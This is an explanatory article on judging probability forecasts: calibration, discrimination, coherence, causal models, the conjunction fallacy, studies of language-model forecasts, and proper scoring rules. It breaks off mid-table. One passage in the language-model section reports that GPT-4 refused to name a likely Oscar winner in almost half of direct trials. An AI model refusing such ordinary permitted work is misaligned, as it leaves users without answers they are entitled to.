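# Testing whether a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated and causally grounded

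## What do calibrated, coherent and causally grounded mean?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that expresses how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Weather services, doctors, insurers and intelligence analysts have produced such forecasts for decades, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now produce them too. A forecast resolves when its outcome becomes known.

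Forecasters use numbers because people can mean different things by the same words. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts under Sherman Kent reported a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Kent later asked his team, who had all agreed on the phrase, what odds they had in mind. One analyst meant about 80% and another meant 20%, according to a passage from Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting* quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*.

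A numerical probability makes clear what the forecaster means, but the listener still has to decide how much to rely on it. Suppose someone tells a town council that a disease outbreak is 70% likely this year, and gives a good explanation. The year is not over, so the council has little besides the explanation to judge the forecast by.

A forecaster's explanation is a poor guide to the accuracy of the forecast. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Some participants read the reasons that others had written, without seeing the probabilities, and rated how useful those reasons were. The ratings had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the individual forecast (.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Luck explains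 part of this weak result, because it blurs any link with a single outcome. Even a composite of reasoning patterns scored by a language model reached only .23 on the same texts. The human ratings correlated more strongly with accuracy across many forecasts by the same person (.40). They also correlated strongly with the length of the reasons (.62), although longer reasons did not go with more accurate forecasts. In a separate comparison, the best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy in one season was their accuracy in the previous season (.70).

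Machine-written explanations influence readers in a similar way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers to quiz questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence, but they were still little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people AI predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. A narrative explanation made people follow the prediction more often, whether or not it was correct, and their accuracy did not improve. Both studies used models that are now old, but they measured how readers respond to explanations.

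AI forecasts are now accurate enough to be useful. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rates the best AI systems about as accurate as superforecasters, people who have been among the most accurate forecasters in large tournaments.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability *p* happen in about a fraction *p* of cases. When a calibrated weather service announces a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 30 of them. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the exact condition as

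E[ *y* | *p*(*x*) = *v* ] = *v*, for every value *v* that the forecaster uses.

Here *p*(*x*) is the forecast for case *x*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecasts are calibrated if, for every forecast value *v*, the average of *y* over the cases with *p*(*x*) = *v* is *v*.

They use an umbrella to illustrate why calibration is useful. Suppose carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and going without one on a wet day means a loss of 0.9. Carrying it is then the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Someone who has only the forecast to go by can apply that rule directly if the forecast is calibrated, but would first have to work out how to correct a miscalibrated one.

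But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster ignores the weather and says 50% every evening. Another has a crystal ball, says 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps anyone choose a day for a picnic.

The first forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. A service that tends to say 80% before wet days and 10% before dry ones discriminates well. If it halved every number, to 40% and 5%, it would discriminate exactly as well, because wet days would still get the higher forecasts, but it would no longer be calibrated. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend separate diagrams for calibration and discrimination.

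Many authors call discrimination "resolution" and the size of the calibration error "reliability", which can mislead readers because a reliability of 0 is the best possible. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) follows this convention.

### What one outcome can show

Suppose the council's forecaster gave an outbreak a 70% chance. That forecast allows for both an outbreak and a healthy town, so neither outcome alone shows whether it was right. Calibration compares a probability with a frequency, and the frequency in a single case can only be 0 or 1. Dawid makes this point about a card game that the player wins 75% of the time, where the success rate on any one deal is either 0% or 100%.

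He also cites a real forecast. Three days after announcing that American troops had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, Barack Obama said of the decision that "this was still a 55/45 situation", because nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. Bin Laden was there, but that does not make 55% correct, since a forecast of 40% or 95% would also have allowed for it.

A single outcome provides a little evidence. If the outbreak happens, it favours a forecaster who said 90% over one who said 70%, by 9 to 7. If it doesn't, that favours the one who said 70%, by 3 to 1, because that forecaster gave a 30% chance of no outbreak and the other gave only 10%. Such ratios accumulate over a long record, but one ratio is weak evidence, and it compares the two forecasters without showing that either probability was right. A single case can conclusively refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

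*Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* argues that people always use probabilities in single cases. A patient deciding on a treatment, for example, needs the number to bear on that one decision. This counts against the view of some philosophers that a probability is a claim about long sequences and has no implications for a single trial. Their view also still relies on a single-case probability, because it says that one particular long sequence will very probably show the expected frequency. The objection seems right, and it means that even a long record gives strong evidence but never proof.

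Dawid's approach compares the forecasts with what happened. A tester can do this without deciding whether an outbreak in a given town has a "true probability", which nobody ever observes.

### Coherence and plausibility

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 30% chance of no rain are coherent, but 70% and 40% are not, because exactly one of the two must happen and so their probabilities must add up to 100%. Checking coherence, unlike checking calibration, doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

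Probabilities can be coherent however badly they match the world. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig give an example in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* Someone who puts 99% on the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% on the claim that it does, is coherent. A similar belief in Thabo Mbeki's South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who puts 99.9% on HIV being the cause and 1% on its not being the cause is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 100.9%, but would have started the treatment programme.

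In everyday speech, "coherent" also describes a story whose parts fit together, which is a different meaning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used it this way when he wrote that confidence depends mostly on "the coherence of the story" and on how easily it comes to mind (reprinted in Value Investing World's *Daniel Kahneman on confidence*, 2015). He added that when people sound very sure, they have probably found a good story, but the story can still be false.

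This second quality is better called narrative plausibility, meaning how convincing an account of the future sounds, as distinct from how probable it is. For example, a story about how a mayor's feud with the water board will end in an outbreak can convince readers who have no evidence that feuds lead to outbreaks. The story can be equally convincing whether its author's probabilities add up to 100% or 130%, and a table of probabilities can be coherent without any story attached.

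### Causal models and interventions

Most forecasters give causes when they explain their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in about 55,000 explanations. They found causal reasoning in 77% of them and statistical reasoning, such as looking up how often similar events have happened, in only 19%. Causal language is therefore not unusual, and it doesn't show that the causes are real or that they affected the forecaster's probability.

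A causal model describes which variables affect which, and can be used to work out the effect of changing one of them. For example, low air pressure brings storms and also makes a barometer fall, so a very small model has one arrow from air pressure to the storm and another from air pressure to the barometer, but none from the barometer to the storm.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, as when someone pushes a barometer's needle down with a finger. Statisticians write this as do(*X*) to distinguish it from observing *X*. A conditional forecast gives the probability of a storm given that the barometer has fallen, P(storm | low reading), which is high. A causal forecast gives the probability of a storm if someone forces the needle down, P(storm | do(low reading)), which is the same as if no one had touched the needle. A sailor can use a conditional forecast to prepare for a storm,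 but judging whether an action would change the weather requires a causal forecast.

A forecaster is causally grounded if its probabilities come from a causal model and change correctly when someone changes the causes. Suppose a doctor is forecasting whether a patient will recover from an infection. If the forecast is causally grounded, the doctor will lower the probability of recovery after learning that the patient will stop taking an effective antibiotic, but won't change it after learning that the patient will stop using a thermometer.

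### Two hundred towns

A made-up example shows how a forecaster can have some of these properties without the others. There are 200 towns. In 100 of them the water supply is contaminated, and the probability of an outbreak this year is 0.5. In the other 100 the water is clean and the probability is 0.1. The example leaves out chance variation, so there are exactly 50 outbreaks in the contaminated towns and 10 in the clean ones, or 60 in all. Contamination makes the water cloudy, nothing else does, and the cloudiness itself is harmless.

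Four forecasters give a probability for every town.

- The base-rate forecaster knows only how often outbreaks happen overall, which is the base rate, and says 0.3 everywhere.
- The storyteller says 0.9 for half the towns and 0.1 for the rest, on the strength of a vivid account of local politics. The politics has no bearing on outbreaks, so each half contains 50 contaminated towns and 50 clean ones.
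- The sign-reader looks at the water and says 0.5 where it is cloudy and 0.1 elsewhere.
- The mechanism forecaster tests for the contamination itself, knows that it causes outbreaks, and says 0.5 where it is present and 0.1 elsewhere.

To check calibration, group the towns by the forecast they received and count the outbreaks in each group.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Towns | Outbreaks | Frequency |
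|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Storyteller | 0.9 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Storyteller | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Sign-reader | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Sign-reader | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Mechanism | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Mechanism | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

The base-rate forecaster, the sign-reader and the mechanism forecaster are all calibrated, because the frequency equals the forecast in each of their rows. The storyteller's forecasts are far from the frequencies in both rows. The storyteller also has no discrimination, despite giving the most extreme probabilities of the four, because outbreaks are exactly as common in the towns marked 0.9 as in the towns marked 0.1. Checking for coherence would not reveal any of this. The storyteller has by far the best story, and all four forecasters are coherent if each gives "no outbreak" the remaining probability.

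Two calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same place. For a town with cloudy water, the base-rate forecaster says 0.3 and the sign-reader says 0.5. Gopalan and Hu point out that such forecasts don't contradict each other, because each number is an average over a different group. The 0.3 describes all 200 towns together and is the average of the 0.5 and the 0.1, just as *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines a group's risk as the average of its members' risks. The base-rate forecaster is right about the group but is no use to a health officer deciding where to send a single mobile clinic.

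As long as cloudiness and contamination occur together, the sign-reader and the mechanism forecaster give the same probability for every town, so outbreak counts can't distinguish them. But only the mechanism forecaster has a causal model, with arrows from contamination to both outbreaks and cloudiness, and none from cloudiness to outbreaks.

The forecasters differ when the health officer asks what a plant that removes the contamination would achieve. The mechanism forecaster can answer that the probability of an outbreak in a contaminated town would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, so 100 such towns could expect 10 outbreaks a year instead of 50. The base-rate forecaster cannot answer, and the storyteller would probably recommend replacing the mayor. The sign-reader has a rule that works but cannot explain why, and would predict wrongly if someone cleared the cloudiness but left the contamination in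 the water.

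## Why do detailed stories seem more probable than they are?

The storyteller in the made-up towns could make an outbreak sound more likely by adding steps. Suppose the mayor's feud with the water board leads to a budget cut, the board puts off repairs, an old pipe cracks, sewage gets into the water, and people fall ill. Each step gives a reason for the next, so the story becomes easier to believe. But any added step might fail to happen, so each one makes the whole story less probable.

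The rule behind this is

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*).

Whenever *A* and *B* both happen, *A* happens, so the pair cannot be more probable than *A*. Judging a conjunction such as "*A* and *B*" more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

To get the probability of the whole story, multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened. If all five are 0.8, the result is

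0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

So a story in which every step is likely still fails to come true about two times in three. For the story to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of about 0.87.

The 0.33 is the probability of this story only. An outbreak could also follow a flood or a broken filter, so the probability of an outbreak by any route is higher. A forecaster who reported 0.33 as the chance of an outbreak would be leaving out the other routes.

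### The invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professional forecasters follow the rule. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely break off relations that year. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

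The second group gave the more detailed event more than three times the probability that the first group gave the break alone. In two similar comparisons, one with 245 students, the more detailed event also received a higher probability. The figures below are geometric means, which are averages less affected by a few high answers.

| Who answered | Event | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
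| Forecasters | Diplomatic break (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption (cause: sharp price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people (cause: Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. Suppose an invasion has a probability of 1%, and a break would follow an invasion 30% of the time. The probability of both is only 0.3%, but the 30% comes to mind more easily and pulls the estimate upwards.

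A motive can have the same effect as a cause. In another of their experiments, 171 students read about a Mr P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked four things that a police investigation might find. One possible finding was that he had killed an employee, and half of the students saw a version that added a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police. Of the students who saw the motive, 50% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of the others. The motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it can only make the finding less probable.

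The link between the two parts seems to matter more than the extra detail itself. When 115 students compared "Mr F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% wrongly chose the second as more probable. The error rate fell to 29% when the person over 55 was a different man, Mr G., whose age had no bearing on Mr F.'s heart.

In the Istanbul experiment, no forecaster saw both versions, so none individually broke the rule. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made 0.47% too high, or the first group may not have thought of an invasion, which would make 0.14% too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both kinds of error, and they accept that scenarios can help people imagine outcomes and see that they are feasible. But they object to relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities.

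### Mistake or misunderstanding?

The best-known version of the fallacy concerns a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer violates the conjunction rule, but 85% chose it. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

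The wording of the question explains some of the students' errors but leaves many unexplained. Next to "bank teller and feminist", the plain "bank teller" can seem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed the plain option to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. In another group, 56% preferred to bet on the feminist bank teller when they imagined winning $10 for being right. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating scale.

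Doctors made the same error within their own field. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 specialists in internal medicine short cases, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by how likely they were. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average across the cases, 91% of the rankings rated the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

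Several psychologists have defended the Linda answers as reasonable given how people converse. Listeners expect a speaker to be informative, and "feminist bank teller" is a more informative guess about Linda than "bank teller". Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman note that a prediction of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although it is less likely to come true. They agree that a preference for informative statements may encourage the fallacy, but doubt that it explains why people also commit it in bets and numerical estimates.

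Gigerenzer (1991) raised a more basic objection, that if probabilities describe only long series, no rule of probability applies to Linda's job, so nobody has broken one. This defence doesn't cover questions about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question.

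When the students estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group, instead of giving percentages, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Later research confirmed that using counts greatly reduces the fallacy, although psychologists still disagreed about why. A forecaster can use this method for a town by imagining 100 similar ones, but it is harder to imagine 100 countries like Poland.

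Knowing the rule also helps only when people see both the conjunction and its parts. Students with advanced training did about as badly as beginners when they saw only one or the other. The town council is in that position when it hears one detailed account of an outbreak. Someone would have to ask the forecaster separately for the probability of an outbreak by any route, which is one of the simplest checks of logical consistency.

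### Explanations in forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) examined about two decades of forecasts by political experts. Experts who explained events through one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, were less accurate than foxes, who drew on many ideas and were more willing to change their minds. Relying on one big idea makes it easier to tell a tidy story and to explain away evidence that doesn't fit.

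Specialist knowledge is not the problem here. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons.

Later studies looked for such habits in forecasters' written reasons, or rationales. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster told a story about Kim Jong Un's psychology, writing that he goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another took a step towards a base rate by noting that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

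They trained a program to recognise the second kind of reasoning, which compares the case with similar past events. They also used an existing tool to measure "dialectical complexity", which is high when a writer weighs opposing arguments. Among 485 forecasters in a 2019 tournament, the correlation with accuracy was .18 for comparisons and .20 for dialectical complexity. In 1,948 yearly records from an earlier tournament, the correlations were .32 and .28. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so these links, though real, each account for only about 3% to 10% of the variation in accuracy.

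In an experiment within the earlier tournament, the organisers gave randomly chosen forecasters training in probability. The training improved their accuracy and made them compare cases more often. This suggests comparing cases helps, though the training could also have improved their forecasts in other ways.

In their 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues built a composite score from the reasoning patterns in forecasters' explanations. The score correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts across all the explanations, and at .51 for forecasters over a season. Extreme confidence was associated with lower accuracy, and so was reducing a complicated situation to a single cause, which recalls Tetlock's hedgehogs. But neither causal reasoning nor reasoning through scenarios was associated with lower accuracy, so telling a story about the future is not by itself a sign of a bad forecaster.

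The score identified weak forecasts better than excellent ones. Accuracy rose steeply with the score among the lowest-scoring third of explanations and barely changed above that. A council could treat a bad explanation as a warning, but would learn little from whether an explanation was decent or impressive.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate forecasters in its data with the 500 least accurate, and found that the accurate ones wrote longer explanations in more difficult language. In the 2026 study, too, forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate over a season (.24), although the length of a single explanation did not predict the accuracy of that forecast.

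### Language models and stories

The Linda problem is so famous that a language model can learn the right answer from its training text without learning the rule. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tests Jev, an AI decision model that gives a probability for each option, by asking whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times, but it got an edited version with the same logical structure wrong all 500 times, giving the right answer an average probability of less than 3%. Jev had probably learned the famous problem and not the rule, though one edited version is not enough to be sure.

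*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changes the problem in the opposite direction, making it trivial. The new description says that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. The paper presents the response of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an example of reasoning corrupted by the familiar puzzle. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations inspired more confidence, so readers may not notice such failures.

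Stories have also seemed to improve a model's predictions. For *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (2024), Pham and Cunningham tested GPT-4 in 2023 on several 2022 Academy Awards, which were presented after its training data ended in September 2021. They asked it 100 times who would win each award, and 100 times to write a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and hears the presenter announce the winner. The table gives the percentage of trials in which GPT-4 named the real winner.

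| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Such high figures may mean that the model had already seen the results. To check, Pham and Cunningham asked it for things it could not have predicted, such as winning lottery numbers from 2022, and it failed.

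Much of the improvement came from getting GPT-4 to answer at all. When asked directly about Best Actor, it refused to choose in almost half of the trials and named several people in another 26%. When it did name one man, it chose the winner, Will Smith, 19 times out of 26. The 100 trials for each award all concern the same outcome, so the table covers only five outcomes.

The stories did less well with economic figures. Pham and Cunningham had GPT-4 write a speech in which Jerome Powell, the head of the US central bank, looks back on the past year's inflation. The figures GPT-4 invented were closer to what consumers had expected than to actual inflation. They became less accurate when the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although that detail was true and relevant.

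In a larger test, writing a story about the event usually made models' forecasts less accurate. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with summaries of recent news. The models either forecast directly or wrote a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day the question resolves. Lu measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25. The script made 11 of the 12 models less accurate. The score of the most accurate model, OpenAI's o3, rose from 0.135 with direct forecasts to 0.199 with the script. On another 130 questions, the script made 10 of the 12 models less accurate.

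Two Claude models gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. They were underconfident even though Lu's prompt stated that the two forecasters are never wrong, which might have pushed the models towards extreme probabilities.

A milder use of stories is to ask a model to think through scenarios before it forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports tests of two such prompts among many others, and neither clearly changed accuracy. The models in Lu's test answered almost every direct question, so a story could no longer help by getting around a refusal.

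## How do scoring rules reward honest probabilities?

The Brier score, which Lu used to compare language models, is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that weather forecasters who knew the grading system could work out which forecast would earn the best grade, often more easily than they could analyse the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score that would give forecasters no reason to do it.

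A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. If *p* is the forecast, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score of one forecast is

(*p* − *y*)².

A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large.

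He illustrated it with ten real rain forecasts, which score 0.095 on the scale used here. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an outbreak has probability *q* but reports *p*. The forecaster expects a loss of (1 − *p*)² with probability *q*, and a loss of *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. The expected loss is therefore

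*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term depends only on what the forecaster believes, so the report can't change it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero if the report matches the belief and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 90%, and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

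Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, so it gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs, though those beliefs can still be wrong. This incentive assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. If a contest pays only the winner, exaggerating can raise a forecaster's chance of coming first even though it worsens their expected score.

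Squaring the error may look like a technicality, but the simpler absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, is improper. Its expected value is

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*).

If *q* is above 0.5, the expected loss falls steadily as *p* rises, so the best report is 100%. If *q* is below 0.5, the best report is 0%. Someone who believes 70% expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

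An improper score can reward severe overconfidence in practice. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs were too similar, with a typical error about 1.55 times their typical spread. They calculated how much to widen or narrow the spread to get the best result on each of several scores. For four proper scores, the best multiplier was between 1.62 and 2.41. For the improper linear score, which amounts to absolute error for a yes-or-no event, it was 0.05. Using that multiplier would have made the already overconfident forecasts 20 times narrower.

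Scoring forecasters by how often the outcome they called more likely happens is proper, but not strictly proper. Someone who believes 70% gets the same expected score from any report above 50%, so they have no reason to report 70% rather than 99%.

### Confident errors and rare events

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at *p* = *q*.

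The two scores differ most when a confident forecaster is wrong. The table shows the losses when an event happens.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

When an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% instead of 1% adds less than 0.02 to the Brier score but 2.30 to the log score. If even one event happens that a forecaster gave a probability of zero, their average log score is infinite, however good their other forecasts were.

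The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters for rare disasters. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing and an engineer says 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 100. The error adds about 0.0001 to the engineer's expected Brier score, about the same as saying 51% when the probability is 50%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the dam error is about 180 times the penalty for saying 51%.

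The difference comes from the decisions that each score reflects. In the umbrella example, losses of 0.1 and 0.9 gave a threshold of 10% for carrying one. More generally, someone with a threshold *c* loses *c* by acting needlessly and 1 − *c* by failing to act when necessary. Imagine many people who follow the same forecast *p*, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event happens, those with thresholds above *p* have failed to act, and their losses add up to

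∫ (1 − *c*) d*c* from *p* to 1 = (1 − *p*)²/2,

which is half the Brier score. The same holds if the event doesn't happen.

Different weights on the thresholds produce different proper scores, a method Gneiting and Raftery credit to the statistician Mark Schervish. The log score gives each threshold *c* the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so a person who takes precautions at 1% counts about 25 times as much as one who waits for 50%. It therefore suits warnings about disasters, where cheap precautions can be worthwhile at very low probabilities. The Brier score is safer if the record may contain a careless forecast of 0%.

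The log score also measures how strongly the outcomes support one forecaster over another. The difference between two forecasters' log scores on an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, such as the earlier 9 to 7. Adding the differences over a record is therefore equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

### Forecasts of quantities

A health officer may need to know how many people will fall ill, not just whether an outbreak will happen. A forecaster can answer with a quantile, a number that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. For example, a 90% quantile of 400 cases means a 90% chance of fewer than 400.

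The quantile score, or pinball score, compares a reported quantile *r* with the outcome *x*. For a quantile at level *α*, the loss is

*α*(*x* − *r*) if *x* is above *r*, and (1 − *α*)(*r* − *x*) if *x* is below it.

If the forecaster says 400 at the 90% level, an outcome of 500 cases gives a loss of 0.9 × 100 = 90, and an outcome of 300 gives a loss of only 10. At level *α*, raising the forecast *r* slightly lowers the loss by *α* per unit when the outcome is above *r* and raises it by 1 − *α* per unit when the outcome is below. The expected changes cancel when the probability of an outcome below *r* is *α*, so reporting the honest quantile gives the lowest expected loss.

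At the 50% level, the pinball score is half the absolute error, so absolute error is a proper score for medians. It is not proper for probabilities, because the median of a yes-or-no outcome is 0 or 1 unless the chances are exactly even. Forecasters scored by absolute error therefore do best by reporting 0 or 1 instead of their actual probability.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to a forecast of the whole distribution. Such a forecast gives, for every number *z*, a probability *F*(*z*) that the outcome will be *z* or less. Each of these is a yes-or-no forecast with its own Brier score, and the CRPS adds them all up:

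CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*x* ≤ *z*})² d*z*,

where 1{*x* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome *x* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. It also equals twice the pinball score averaged over all levels.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of no cases and a 50% chance of 100 cases. If there are no cases, *F*(*z*) is 0.5 between 0 and 100, whereas a perfect forecast would have 1, so the CRPS is 100 × (1 − 0.5)² = 25. The CRPS is also 25 if there are 100 cases. Someone who predicts exactly 50 cases gets a worse score of 50 either way, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. Both scores are in cases, so they are easy to compare.

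The log score for a quantity depends only on how much probability the forecaster put at the exact outcome. The CRPS also gives credit for probability placed nearby, so if there are 100 cases, a forecaster who expected about 95 scores better than one who expected about 10.

Some forecasters give only a range, such as one with a 95% chance of containing the outcome. Checking only how often the ranges contain the outcome can miss bad forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery compared methods on 100,000 forecasts of a simulated series, and each method's ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges, 3.79 wide on average, shrank its range to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. They used a proper score that adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the outcome, so lower scores are better. That method scored 10.64, while ranges that followed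 the true uncertainty scored 9.55, even though they were wider, at 4.00 on average.

### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in a single number. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate them in 1973.

Put all the cases with the same forecast into one group. In group *k*, let *p*ₖ be the forecast and *o*ₖ the fraction of cases in which the event happened. The average loss in the group is

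*o*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)² + (1 − *o*ₖ)*p*ₖ² = (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ).

This is the algebra from the proof of honesty, with the observed frequency in place of the belief. Now let *o* be the frequency over all cases, and average over the groups, weighting each by its size. The average of *o*ₖ is *o*, and the average of *o*ₖ² is *o*² plus the average of (*o*ₖ − *o*)². So the average of *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ) is *o*(1 − *o*) minus the average of (*o*ₖ − *o*)², which gives

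Brier score = average of (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − average of (*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) calls these terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Miscalibration is the distance between forecasts and frequencies. Discrimination is how much the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same cases.

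Of the 200 towns, 30% had outbreaks, so the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table adds an overconfident mechanism forecaster, who also tests for contamination but gives contaminated towns a probability of 0.9 and clean towns 0.1.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
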